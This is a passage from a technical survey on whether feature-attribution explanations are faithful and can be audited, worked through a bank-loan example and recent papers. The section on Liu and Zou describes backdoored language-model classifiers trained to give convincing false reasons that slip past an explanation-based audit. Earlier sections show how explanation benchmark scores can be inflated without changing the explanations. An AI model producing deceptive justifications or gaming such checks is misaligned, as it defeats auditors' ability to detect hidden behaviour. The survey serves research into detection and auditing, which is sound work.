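| Reasons named | Shapley total | Risk added by these two factors alone | Risk removed by correcting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Credit history and credit use | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Late payments and credit use | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Sufficiency gives the same result as the Shapley method, while comprehensiveness is highest for late payments paired with either credit use or credit history. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone isn't a general solution either, because it assigns no importance to two bad factors that would each trigger the same penalty. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave open how a notice should treat joint effects.

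### Errors from hidden features

Computing any of these scores requires the model's output when some features are missing. Models are rarely trained on such inputs, so the output may change simply because a feature is missing, regardless of what that feature contributed. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumour". Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan, with the tumour still visible, changed the label to "healthy". A removal test would wrongly count the blacked-out parts as evidence of a tumour.

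Such errors tend to favour one class, and this skew is called missingness bias. The usual measure hides features at random and compares how often the model predicts each class:

missingness bias = D_KL( class frequencies on masked inputs ‖ class frequencies on full inputs ).

On one of the image datasets, the bias was 0.170. If the unit is nats and a model labels half of the full scans healthy, that bias corresponds to it labelling about 78% of the masked scans healthy.

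The correction, called MCal, leaves the model unchanged and replaces its raw class scores z with Wz + b. Sridhar and colleagues fit the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected decision on a masked input matches the model's decision on the full input. With four classes, W and b contain only 20 numbers in total, and the fitting problem has no false optima where training could get stuck. They fit a separate correction for each proportion of hidden features.

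MCal reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.0088 on that image dataset. In the same example, a bias of 0.0088 means labelling about 57% of masked scans healthy. On one tabular dataset, the bias fell from 0.102 to 0.00002. Retraining the whole model on masked inputs left a bias of about 0.006 on each of the three tabular datasets and between 0.0007 and 0.027 on the three image datasets. MCal's advantage seems to come from using several corrections, because a single correction for all proportions usually did worse than retraining.

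A low bias doesn't show that the model handles masked inputs well. The measure compares only overall frequencies, so a model that guessed at random in the right proportions would score zero. MCal also improved accuracy on masked inputs, which is more reassuring. LIME and SHAP explanations of brain scans also got better sufficiency scores after the correction, but this is weaker evidence because MCal trains the model to keep its original decision when features are hidden, and sufficiency measures much the same thing.

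### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

Masked text is easy to tell apart from ordinary text, and *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* used this to inflate both ERASER scores. The researchers put a detector network in front of a text classifier. The detector classifies each input as a full text, an explanation on its own, or a text with the explanation removed. Full texts go to the original classifier. The system outputs 100% confidence in the original decision for an explanation on its own, and 0% for a text without its explanation.

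The table gives results for film reviews, with the top 10% of words as the explanation. Sufficiency has its sign reversed here, so higher is better in both columns, and the two scores add up to at most 1.

| How the words were chosen | Comprehensiveness, before and after | Reversed sufficiency, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 → 0.89 | −0.11 → −0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | −0.08 → −0.09 |
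| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | −0.01 → 0.00 |
| At random | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.06 → 0.12 |

On the film reviews, the classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4 throughout, while comprehensiveness rose by an average of 0.59 and sufficiency by 0.05. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the average gains were 0.63 and 0.20. Sufficiency had less room to improve on the film reviews because the classifier was already 85.8% confident, on average, when given only the explanation. With the detector in place, randomly highlighted words scored better than every genuine method did without it.

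So two systems can make the same decisions, give the same explanations and get very different scores. This is a serious problem for a leaderboard that compares systems from different developers. It matters less for someone comparing two explanations of one model that they trained themselves, because manipulating the scores this way requires changing the model. Even then, the scores depend on how the model treats text that nobody would write.

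Later research has tried adding masked inputs to the training data. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on partly masked text and found no loss of performance on 16 datasets. *F-Fidelity* (2024) also uses fine-tuning to reduce the mismatch between masked inputs and training data when scoring explanations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated kind of edit and the model was trained on inputs edited in that way. Such training makes tests on masked inputs more meaningful if the developer is honest, but a dishonest developer who controls the training could still teach the model to treat masked text differently.

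Researchers can also manipulate the result without changing the model. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three explanation methods on handwritten digits, using a score for which lower is better. When they replaced pixels with random noise, LRP came last with 25.19, behind Kernel SHAP (23.94) and Saliency (20.23). When they blurred the pixels, LRP came first with 19.31, ahead of Saliency (22.96) and Kernel SHAP (24.87). Both ways of hiding pixels are common, so a researcher could report only the one that favours their method. Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods across many settings, which makes such choices harder to exploit, though researchers still have to choose the settings.

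A score can rise simply because an explanation keeps more words. "Soft" versions of the ERASER scores keep or remove each word with a probability that depends on the importance the explanation assigns it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) tested these scores on film reviews with Llama 3.1. Random importance values kept about 80 words on average and scored 0.132 on soft sufficiency, where higher is better. DeepLIFT, an established method, kept about 20 words and scored 0.087.

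Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's importance values to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. Averaged over five datasets, random values then had the lowest sufficiency on both models tested. But most methods beat random values only when the test kept more than half of the text. Either the models need a lot of context or the methods rank the most important words badly, and the experiment doesn't show which.

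Language models that generate text are harder to measure. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that comprehensiveness was limited for every method it tested, because a model can fill in missing material from memory. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proves that one test of language models' own explanations gives a perfect score to a model that mentions every change, even those that didn't matter.

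### How many queries an explanation needs

LIME and KernelSHAP, a general-purpose version of SHAP, both run the model on randomly masked copies of an input and fit a linear model to the outputs. In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) ask how many of these runs, or queries, any such method needs to identify the relevant features. They treat the problem as communication over a noisy channel, where the message is the set of relevant features and each query supplies a limited amount of information about it.

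If k of d features are relevant and every set of that size is equally likely, identifying the right one takes

log₂ (d choose k) bits.

There are 75,287,520 ways to choose 5 features from 100, so finding the right five takes about 26.2 bits of information. If each query supplies 0.5 bits, reliably identifying them takes at least 53 queries, because 52 would supply only 26 bits. Half as many queries would supply about 13 bits, enough to narrow the 75 million candidates to roughly 9,000.

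The figure of 0.5 bits is an assumption. In the paper's model, a query with a given mask supplies

½ log₂(1 + V/σ²) bits,

where V is the variance in the output due to the unknown feature weights and σ² is the variance of the noise. This gives 0.5 bits when the two are equal. If V is 15 times the noise, each query supplies 2 bits and the minimum falls to 14 queries. Some of this information is about how much the features matter and not which ones they are, so the true minimum may be higher. A model that returns only yes or no can never supply more than one bit per query, so finding 5 features among 100 would take at least 27 queries.

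The main theorem is a strong converse. Let R be the number of bits needed divided by the number of queries T, and let C be the most information that one query can supply. If R is greater than C, then for some positive constant A,

probability of error ≥ 1 − e^(−AT).

Failure becomes almost certain as the problem and the number of queries grow together, which is a stronger result than showing that some errors are unavoidable. The result holds for any algorithm, however much computing power it has, even if it chooses each mask based on the earlier answers. For a single small problem, the threshold is less sharp, and a method could still succeed by luck with 52 queries.

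The LIME calculation assumes that only a few features matter. The KernelSHAP calculation allows all of them to matter, so the minimum number of queries grows at least in proportion to the number of features. Both assume that the features' effects roughly add up and that the rest of the output, including interactions between features, behaves like random noise. The bank's rule fits these assumptions badly because it depends on an interaction. When Karakaya and Ercetin added strong interactions to a simulated model, linear methods kept making errors even without random noise.

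They also tested how close practical methods come to the limit, using simulated models with two relevant features out of 12. There are 66 possible pairs, so identifying the right one takes about 6 bits. An optimal decoder, which fits a regression to every pair and keeps the best, became reliable at close to the theoretical minimum number of queries. The Lasso, the kind of regression associated with LIME, needed more. Ordinary least squares, which stands in for KernelSHAP's regression, needed the most.

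Least squares estimates a weight for every feature, so with 100 features it needs at least 100 queries for a unique answer, compared with the minimum of 53 in the earlier example. The optimal decoder would need to fit over 75 million regressions for the same problem. The theorem covers only the number of queries, and computing the answer can also be hard, as it is when finding the smallest sufficient reasons.

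Image explanations can reach the limit quickly because dividing an image more finely creates more candidate explanations. Suppose the relevant part of an image covers a tenth of its area. Choosing 6 of 60 regions takes about 26 bits, but choosing 1,000 of 10,000 pixels takes about 4,700. At 0.5 bits each, 800 queries supply 400 bits, which is more than enough to identify the regions but far too few to identify the pixels. A method that assumed the relevant pixels were next to each other would need fewer bits.

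Karakaya and Ercetin demonstrated this with a photograph of an astronaut and a simulated model that responded only to the face. With 800 queries, an explanation based on about 60 regions located the face, while one based on about 10,000 pixels failed. With 300 queries, the explanations were accurate for well under 150 regions and got worse quickly as the number approached 300. They attribute this decline to the information limit, but at 300 regions a linear regression also has as many unknowns as queries, so a better decoder might have worked with more regions.

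## Which definitions hold up when the model is adversarial

Someone who builds a model to mislead people usually can't change its decisions on real inputs, because customers and regulators can check those against the records. The builder can change anything the records don't determine. Whether a definition holds up therefore depends mostly on the evidence it uses, which can be the model's decisions on real inputs, its decisions on edited inputs, its internal activations, or the whole function from possible inputs to decisions.

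### 256 models with the same records

The bank's records fix the decision for the eight inputs that occur. For each of the eight where the postcode disagrees with the income, the builder can choose either decision, so there are

2⁸ = 256

models that treat every real applicant exactly as the bank's rule does. One of them is the rule itself. Another uses the postcode wherever the rule uses income.

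| Definition | Evidence it uses | Can it separate income from postcode? | What the builder can change for free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, EVAL-X, STRIPE-X, precision among real applicants | decisions on real inputs | no | nothing |
| Probability of necessity, ERASER scores, precision with independent bits | decisions on edited inputs | yes | decisions on impossible inputs |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | activations swapped between real inputs | no | the wiring, and the response to combinations of activations that no input produces |
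| Sufficient reasons, contrastive sets | the whole function | yes | which reasons hold, but not whether a proven reason is true |

For any given selector, all 256 models get the same scores on the criteria in the first row. The builder can't manipulate these scores without changing a real decision, but nobody can tell from the scores which of the 256 models the bank is running.

Editing Ana's file can narrow this down. If we take away her job, her file matches the sixth row of the table, an applicant the bank refused. If we change her savings so that they pass, it matches Ben's. The records fix both results. But changing only her income or only her postcode produces an applicant who doesn't exist, and the model's builder has chosen the decision for each. Income alone is necessary in 64 of the models, postcode alone in 64, both in 64 and neither in 64.

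Real models have far more inputs on which a builder could change the output, because even a billion records would cover almost none of the possible inputs to a model with 100 yes-or-no features. But many of the uncovered inputs could still occur, so the builder can't change the output on all of them without risking the model's accuracy.

Sufficient reasons also depend on the eight impossible inputs. The pairs {e, i} and {e, p} are each a sufficient reason for Ana's approval in 64 of the models, with 16 models in both groups. In the other 144, neither pair is enough and {e, i, p} is a sufficient reason. But if an exact check confirms that {e, i} is sufficient, any real or invented applicant with Ana's values for e and i gets the loan, whatever the builder intended.

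Some features will appear in these reasons however the builder fills in the gaps. If two real applicants differ in only one feature and get different decisions, every sufficient reason for either of them must include that feature. Ana and the man in the sixth row differ only in employment, so employment is in all of Ana's sufficient reasons in all 256 models. The same would be true of a protected attribute such as sex if two real applicants differed only in sex and only one got the loan. A feature with a perfect proxy has no such guarantee, because real applicants never differ in that feature alone. Nobody differs from Ana in income alone, so no real applicant forces income into her sufficient reasons.

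One drawback is that impossible applicants affect the result. In the 144 models, Ana's explanation can include both her income and her postcode, although either would be enough to predict the decision for any real applicant with her job. The check also requires access to the model itself.

The builder has even more freedom inside a network. The bank's networks A and B make the same decision on all 16 inputs using different internal units. Interchange interventions can also put a network into states that no input produces. In network A, h is on only for employed applicants and k only for unemployed ones, so only a swap can turn both on. A builder could make the network refuse whenever both are on. The decision on every input would stay the same, but the interchange intervention accuracy of the two-route model would fall from 100% to 93.75%, because four of the 64 swaps turn on both units.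 A builder could also use such states to make a wrong account look better, even without an unrestricted alignment map. If all the inputs are real, swapping h can't separate income from postcode, because "employed and income passes" and "employed and postcode listed" have the same value for every real applicant.

### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turn this kind of counting into a test of explanations. They start with all the models that someone considers possible and keep those that give the known decision for one input. They then keep only the models for which the explanation would also be correct. An explanation is non-trivial if this last step removes at least one model. It is informative if the models that remain are also less flexible, as measured by their Rademacher complexity:

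R_n = average of the highest value of (1/n) Σ σ_j f(x_j) among the remaining models f.

Here the x_j are n randomly drawn real inputs and each σ_j is a random label, +1 or −1. The measure is high if, for almost any set of labels, some remaining model can match them.

Suppose we know only that the bank approved Ana, so the model could be any function of the four features that approves her. Let approval be +1 and refusal −1, then draw one applicant at random from the eight real kinds and assign a random label. If we draw Ana, every model predicts +1, which matches the label half the time, so the average score is 0. For any other applicant, some model matches either label, so the score is 1. The complexity is the average over the eight kinds, which is 7/8. The next table shows the complexity after we learn one more fact about Ana's loan.

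| What we learn | What it tells us about real applicants | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| {e, i} is sufficient for approval | the bank approves Ben | 6/8 |
| Losing only her job would reverse the decision | the bank refuses the man in the sixth row | 6/8 |
| Changing only her income would reverse it | nothing | 7/8 |
| Changing only her postcode would not reverse it | nothing | 7/8 |

The last two facts are true of the model, and each rules out half of the possible functions. They would help someone identify the bank's formula. But an auditor looking for discrimination needs to know how the bank treats other real people, and can't learn that from either fact.

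Günther and colleagues prove the same point for SHAP, using an example with two numerical features that are always equal. SHAP's default version runs the model on inputs where the two features differ. Changing the model's outputs on those inputs can produce the required SHAP scores without affecting any real prediction, so the scores carry no information about real predictions.

Their results also cover cases without perfect proxies. If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, SHAP explanations are uninformative even when every combination of features can occur, and so are anchors with a precision below 1. A deep enough tree can fit any finite sample of labels in tiny regions and still have the stated precision overall. This argument needs continuous features, where a finite sample has zero probability. In the bank example, a precision of 3/4 would rule out some ways of treating real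 applicants. Anchors with a precision of 1 can be informative because they fix the decision throughout a region.

An honest bank's training procedure is unlikely to produce an arbitrary tree, so its explanations may be more informative than these theorems imply. But if the builder wants to mislead, the worst case is the relevant one.

Explanations become more useful if the model is known to be simple. SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth, given a large enough sample. Of the bank's 256 models, only two are decision trees that check at most two features for each applicant. Both check employment first, then savings if the applicant is unemployed. If the applicant is employed, one checks income and the other checks postcode. If the bank's model is known to be one of these two, changing the postcode in Ana's file would identify it. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could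 disclose such limits on the model, or state that an explanation stays nearly the same throughout a region around the input. If the developer isn't trusted, someone else has to check these statements too.

### Auditing from the outside

Researchers have built models whose standard explanations look harmless while their decisions discriminate. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that this reflects a general limit on auditing. They focus on models that give equal outcomes for unequal reasons. For example, a bank's model might approve two applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic, but count debt more heavily against one of them. Popoola and Sheppard call explanations fair if people with the same relevant features receive the same distribution of explanations in every protected group.

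They argue that for any explanation method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, there is a fair model and an unfair one that receive identical explanations. Their proof sketch relies on a model that behaves one way on real data and another way on the auditor's queries. They conclude that no explanation method of this kind can certify that a model reasons fairly.

The proposition needs a correction. Its definition of "unfair" applies to the explanations themselves, so two models with the same explanation for every person would both pass or both fail. The argument makes sense if "unfair" instead describes how the model treats real people. It also assumes that the auditor's queries differ from real inputs and don't cover every possibility. In the bank example, 16 queries would reveal the entire function if the bank answered them with the model it actually uses. An auditor who queried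 the model only on real applicants would see their true decisions but couldn't tell which of the 256 models produced them.

Popoola and Sheppard also make the causal argument that nobody can observe the same person with two values of a protected attribute. As with the probability of necessity, this matters less for a fixed model, because an auditor can run the model on both versions of a person's file. But the auditor still needs causal assumptions to decide which other features should change along with the attribute.

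Audits are still useful because a failed audit can reveal a real problem. Popoola and Sheppard recommend a six-step procedure that includes comparing explanations across groups and changing the protected attribute in individual files. They describe a passed audit as a lower bound on fairness, but this seems too strong, since by their own argument a very unfair model could pass. They expect inspecting the weights and training data to give stronger guarantees, but not to solve the problem completely.

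An auditor who uses only real inputs avoids the problem with edited files but may need an enormous number of inputs. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who receives a random sample of real inputs with the model's decision and explanation for each. An explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model there. The auditor tries to estimate how many explanations have a rule that disagrees with the model too often within its region.

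The number of cases needed depends mainly on how much of the data each region contains. Ana's {e, i} covers a quarter of all applicants, so about 25 of every 100 records could be used to check it. If an explanation listed 20 independent features, each equally likely to be 1 or 0, only about one applicant in a million would match it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that small regions make auditing hard for any method within their framework. They conclude that groups of users who pool their explanations can't verify them in typical high-dimensional settings, and that an auditor would need more access to the model.

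Passing this kind of audit shows only that the explanations fit the data. The explanation "employed and lives in the listed district" would pass perfectly for Ana. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that passing is necessary for trust but not sufficient.

Explanation methods disagree enough that a company can often get the answer it prefers by choosing among them, without tampering with anything. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

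### Certified pixels

The person who supplies the input can also be an adversary. Tiny changes to a photograph can alter its explanation without affecting the prediction. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee against this for individual pixels, which works with any method that scores pixels.

The procedure first marks the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant. It then adds random noise to the image many times and recomputes the marks. If a pixel gets the same mark with a probability above a threshold τ, the procedure certifies that mark. Otherwise it abstains. The certified marks stay the same for any change to the image whose total size, measured as a Euclidean distance, is below

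R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ),

where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, the radius is 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10. Anani and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image and a confidence level of 99.9%.

The radius is small. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1, a change with a Euclidean norm of 0.10 could alter one value by a tenth of its range, or all of them by about 0.00026 each, roughly a fifteenth of one step on a 256-step scale. The guarantee applies to the map computed from the noisy copies, which can differ from the original explanation.

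Anani and colleagues tested 12 explanation methods on five image classifiers, using 100 images. For explanations computed at the level of input pixels, RISE, which hides random parts of the image, had the highest share of certified pixels, followed by LRP, which traces the output back through the network. Several gradient-based methods had almost none. To check whether the certified pixels were in the right place, they put four images of different classes in a grid and asked for an explanation of one class. At K = 10%, nearly all the pixels certified as important for RISE and LRP were in the correct image.

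A stable explanation can still be wrong. Plain gradients and a variant called guided backpropagation, computed at the network's last spatial layer, both had very high certification rates but located the correct image no better than chance. On one classifier, they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every input. Removing the pixels they marked made the classifier's confidence fall steeply, which would normally count in their favour. Anani and colleagues suspect that deleting pixels in a grid pattern disrupts the classifier regardless of what the pixels show.

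The certificate limits what someone can do by changing the photograph, but it takes the model as given, so it doesn't protect against a dishonest model builder. If a model always led to the same harmless explanation, every pixel would be easy to certify.

### Networks that stand in for the model

Explanations based on a language model's internal features often come from a second network. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations from a few active features, while a transcoder uses a few active features to imitate one of the model's computing blocks. People then label the features and read the model's "thoughts" from the active ones. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) calls both kinds interpretable replacement networks and tests whether their features stay the same when the wording changes.

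One study compared the 20 most active features before and after paraphrasing in five small open models, from GPT-2 to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. It measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either, so 1 means identical lists. When one word was replaced with a synonym, the overlap in the worst layer ranged from 0.27 for GPT-2's autoencoder to 0.70 for its transcoder, or roughly 8 and 16 shared features out of 20. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, these figures fell to 0.05 and 0.38, or about 2 and 11 shared features.

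The researchers searched for worst cases. In their main example, the word "culture" refers to growing a biological sample. Four of the eight strongest features had biological labels, and none of those four remained in the top eight after the attack. But the search covered blends of the activations that different paraphrases produce, so the blend it found may not match any sentence someone could type.

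A high overlap isn't enough either. A replacement network that always showed the same harmless features would score a perfect 1 while revealing nothing about the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore also require the replacement to compute nearly the same thing as the part of the model it stands for. Within a set of activations around the input, it is δ-equivalent if

largest difference in any coordinate between the two outputs ≤ δ

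for every point in the set.

To prove this, a verifier passes the whole set through both networks at once and calculates an upper limit on the difference. This limit may be too loose, but the true difference can't exceed it. The researchers checked the added steps of this proof by computer. Attacks provide a lower limit by finding actual differences. For GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so the replacements do become less accurate there, and the rise isn't just due to the verifier losing precision.

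The same calculation can certify individual features. It gives the lowest and highest value each feature can take within the set. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's sixth-layer autoencoder to lower the certified limit on the error. That limit fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell by 81% to 13.9. But only two or three of the original top 20 features were certain to stay in the top 20. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the model, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. If the model's computation changes, a faithful replacement should show different features.

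An interpretation therefore has a certificate only if the replacement's error is provably small and the features in question provably stay active. Even then, the certificate covers only one layer and a limited set of activations. To cover the whole model, each layer's possible outputs would have to fit inside the set of activations checked for the next layer. At GPT-2's sixth layer, the checked sets are still about five times too small. Because the proof compares the replacement with the actual network, it doesn't depend on the builder's honesty. But it can't establish that the labels are right, or that the replacement has a feature for whatever an auditor is worried about.

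### Reasons as traces

Many language models give a short reason with each decision. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, use these reasons to look for backdoors, hidden rules that make a classifier choose the attacker's label whenever a trigger appears in the text. The auditor can't see inside the model and doesn't know the trigger, but has 256 clean examples.

Their first test, Groundedness Drift, checks whether the reason is about the text at all. The score is 1 minus the larger of two measures: the share of the reason's content words that also occur in the text, and the reason's similarity to the closest clause. Cases that score above a cut-off go to a human reviewer. Each label has its own cut-off, set from the clean examples with the aim of flagging about 5% of clean texts.

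Liu and Zou tested two 7-billion-parameter models on five datasets with four kinds of attack. Without the audit, the attacks succeeded at least 98.7% of the time. With the audit, at most 2% of attacks got the attacker's label past the test in 37 of the 40 combinations of model, dataset and attack. The highest success rate was 50%, for one attack on a Qwen model that sorted news articles. The same attack on a Mistral model succeeded 1% of the time, so the failure seems to depend on how a particular model writes its reasons.

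The test works because these attackers changed the labels without training the model to justify them. Liu and Zou then trained the Qwen model to also give convincing reasons for the attacker's label, much as a selector and a guesser can learn to collude. After this training, between 69% and 92% of attacks passed the test, depending on the type of attack, at a cut-off meant to flag 10% of clean texts.

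In a second test, the model quotes its evidence, then labels the quotes alone, the text without the quotes, and separate parts of the text. The test checks whether the label changes as it should, much like the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores from ERASER. It reduced the share of attacks that passed to between 46% and 63%. Allowing the test to flag 20% of clean texts lowered the share to between 43% and 51%, which is still far too high for an automatic filter.

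Liu and Zou call explanations "useful traces, not certificates". They distinguish between reasons that refer to the input, reasons that support the label, and reasons that caused the decision. Their tests are good at detecting reasons that don't refer to the input, but only partly detect reasons that don't support the label, and they don't establish whether a reason caused the decision. The second test also relies on the compromised model to evaluate its own evidence. A separate verifier might do better, but would cost more to run.

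## A precision bound from an honest and a hostile selector

For the bank's eight kinds of applicant, counting rows gives the precision of any feature set. This doesn't work for photographs, because a patch large enough to identify the class usually appears in only one picture in the dataset. Researchers can instead train a network to estimate the class from partial inputs, but a selector can then exploit that network's mistakes. Wäldchen and colleagues replace the estimate with a game in which an honest selector and a hostile one send features to the same classifier. The classifier's error rates with the two selectors give a lower bound on the precision of the honest selector's features.

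### Who sees what

The game adapts the Merlin-Arthur protocol from complexity theory, in which an unreliable prover called Merlin sends evidence to a verifier called Arthur. The classifier version splits the prover into two players.

| Player | Sees | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Merlin, the honest selector | the whole input | choose features that lead Arthur to the right class |
| Morgana, the hostile selector | the whole input | choose features that lead Arthur to the wrong class |
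| Arthur, the classifier | only the features he receives | name the class, or answer "don't know" |

Arthur doesn't know which selector sent the features. Both selectors have to choose from what the input contains, usually within a size limit, so Morgana can hide features but can't invent them. In *Interactive Classification 2*, a blog post about the game, a feature can be any property that a set of inputs share, such as a shape that may appear anywhere in an image, and not just a pixel or a form field.

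The completeness error ε_c is the share of inputs for which Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's features. The soundness error ε_s is the share for which Morgana gets him to name the wrong one. If either error differs between the two classes, the theory uses the larger value. In the loan example, the class is the bank's decision, so Arthur has to reproduce that decision from the few boxes he sees.

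Arthur needs to be able to answer "don't know" because Morgana can always send him an uninformative feature. Suppose she shows him only that an applicant has a job. Half of employed applicants get the loan, so if Arthur had to choose, either answer would be wrong for half of them. If he abstains, she fails to fool him. But abstaining counts as an error when the features come from Merlin, so always abstaining would give Arthur perfect soundness and zero completeness.

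This is a reasonable thing to require of a classifier anyway. Covering part of a photograph of a dog may lower a good classifier's confidence, but it shouldn't make the classifier confidently label the dog a cat.

### How Morgana breaks a private code

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the game with pictures of boats and islands. Sea and sky appear equally often in both classes, so neither is evidence of the class. Without Morgana, Merlin can still show the sea in every boat picture and the sky in every island picture. Arthur learns the code and classifies every picture correctly. This is encoding, in which Merlin's choice of features gives Arthur more information about the class than the features themselves do.

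Morgana can use the same code to fool Arthur. She shows him the sky from a picture of a boat, and he answers "island". Arthur can't tell who sent a feature, so he can protect himself only by answering "don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin then can't use the code either and has to show the boat itself, which Morgana can't find in a picture of an island.

The same happens at the bank with the selector that shows the employment box for approved applicants and nothing for the rest. Morgana would fool Arthur on every applicant by showing nothing for approved applicants and the employment box for the rest.

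The general argument is that an uninformative feature must also appear in the other class, where Morgana can find it. Most of the theory deals with the exception to this argument.

### Average precision and information

To define the average precision of a selector M, draw an input y and let M choose features from it. Then draw a second input x from those that contain the same features, and check whether x and y have the same class c:

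Pr(M) = average over y of P( c(x) = c(y) | x contains M(y) ).

The condition requires only that x contains the features, not that M would have chosen them for x, so a private code doesn't raise the score. For example, when the selector shows Arthur income for employed applicants and savings for everyone else, he can reproduce every decision, but each value he sees has a precision of only 3/4, so the average precision is also 3/4.

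Average precision also limits how uncertain the class can be. If a feature has precision q and there are two classes, the remaining uncertainty is the binary entropy

H_b(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

The curve of H_b bends downwards everywhere, so the average of H_b(q) over all inputs can't exceed H_b of the average q (this is Jensen's inequality). Subtracting from the entropy of the class, H(c), gives

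average information ≥ H(c) − H_b( Pr(M) ).

For the selector above, the bound is 1 − H_b(0.75) = 0.189 bits, which is exact because every feature has the same precision. If Merlin instead shows job and income for everyone, the precision is 1 for the employed and 0.5 for the unemployed. The average precision is still 0.75, so the bound is still 0.189 bits, but the true value is 0.5 bits.

"Information" here means the drop in uncertainty from learning that an input contains the features. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025), which applies the game to concepts instead of pixels, restates the inequality using a yes-or-no variable that records whether an input contains them. The restated inequality is false. The values e = 1 and i = 1 together have a precision of 1, so it would imply a full bit of information. But three quarters of applicants don't have both values,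 and learning only whether someone has them gives 0.311 bits on average.

A high average precision can also include some inputs with low precision, but it limits how many. If Merlin's features have an average precision of 0.99, the average shortfall from 1 is 0.01, so at most 10% of inputs can have a shortfall above 0.1. The precision is therefore at least 0.9 for at least 90% of inputs.

### The min-max theorem

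The simpler of the two theorems assumes that Arthur and Morgana play perfectly, while Merlin can use any strategy. Arthur fails on an input if Merlin can't convince him of the right class or Morgana can convince him of the wrong one. For a given Merlin, let

ε_M = min over Arthur, max over Morgana, of P( Arthur fails on x ).

By the theorem, one can remove at most a share ε_M of the data so that Merlin's features have an average precision of 1 on the rest.

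The proof starts by removing every input on which Arthur fails. Suppose two of the remaining inputs, x and y, belong to different classes, and x contains the features that Merlin shows for y. Arthur answers those features with the class of y, because Merlin succeeds on y. Morgana could then show him the same features from x and get the wrong answer. That means Arthur fails on x, so x would already have been removed. Merlin's features therefore determine the class on the remaining inputs.

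For the selector that shows either income or savings, even the best Arthur fails on half of the bank's applicants. One suitable half to keep is the applicants whose income and savings both pass or both fail, since either feature then settles the decision. The trouble is with the other half, who pass on one feature and fail on the other.

A small ε_M does not guarantee high precision on the full data, such as Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_M, because the few inputs that the theorem removes can be the ones that make the features uninformative.

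### Fish, fruit and asymmetric feature correlation

Wäldchen and colleagues show this with an odd dataset of 14 images. There are six different fish and six different fruits.

| | Six images with one item each | One crowded image |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | a different fish in each | all six fruits |
| Class B | a different fruit in each | all six fish |

Merlin shows a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, and Arthur answers accordingly. This works on the 12 images with a single item but fails on the two crowded ones, where Merlin has no suitable item to show and Morgana has many. So ε_M is 2/14, or 1/7, and the hoped-for guarantee would be a precision of at least 6/7.

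The true precision is 1/2. Each fish appears in exactly one image of each class, so seeing a particular fish gives Arthur no information about the class. But the fish as a group are good evidence for class A, because six of the seven images that contain any fish belong to it. This happens because the fish are spread over six images in class A but all appear in the same image in class B. Morgana can exploit the code only in that one class B image.

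Asymmetric feature correlation, written κ, measures how far this can go. Take a collection F of features and a class, and consider only inputs that contain something from F. For a feature z in F, let

κ(z, F) = P( x contains z | other class ) / P( x contains z | this class ).

For the fish and class A, the numerator is 1, because the crowded image contains every fish, and the denominator is 1/6. The ratio is therefore 6, the factor by which the odds for the group and the odds for a single fish differ. For a whole dataset, κ is the largest average ratio over all choices of the collection F and the class, where each average uses the worst feature from F in each input of the class.

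At the bank, if Merlin can send only one feature, κ is 2. The worst collection for the approved class consists of e = 1, e = 0, i = 0 and s = 0. Every applicant has at least one of these values. Failing income and failing savings are each three times as common among the refused as among the approved, while each employment status is equally common in both classes. Of the four approved applicants, Ana has failing savings and the applicant in the seventh row has a failing income, so they each score 3. Ben and the applicant in the fifth row have neither, so they each score 1, and the average is 2.

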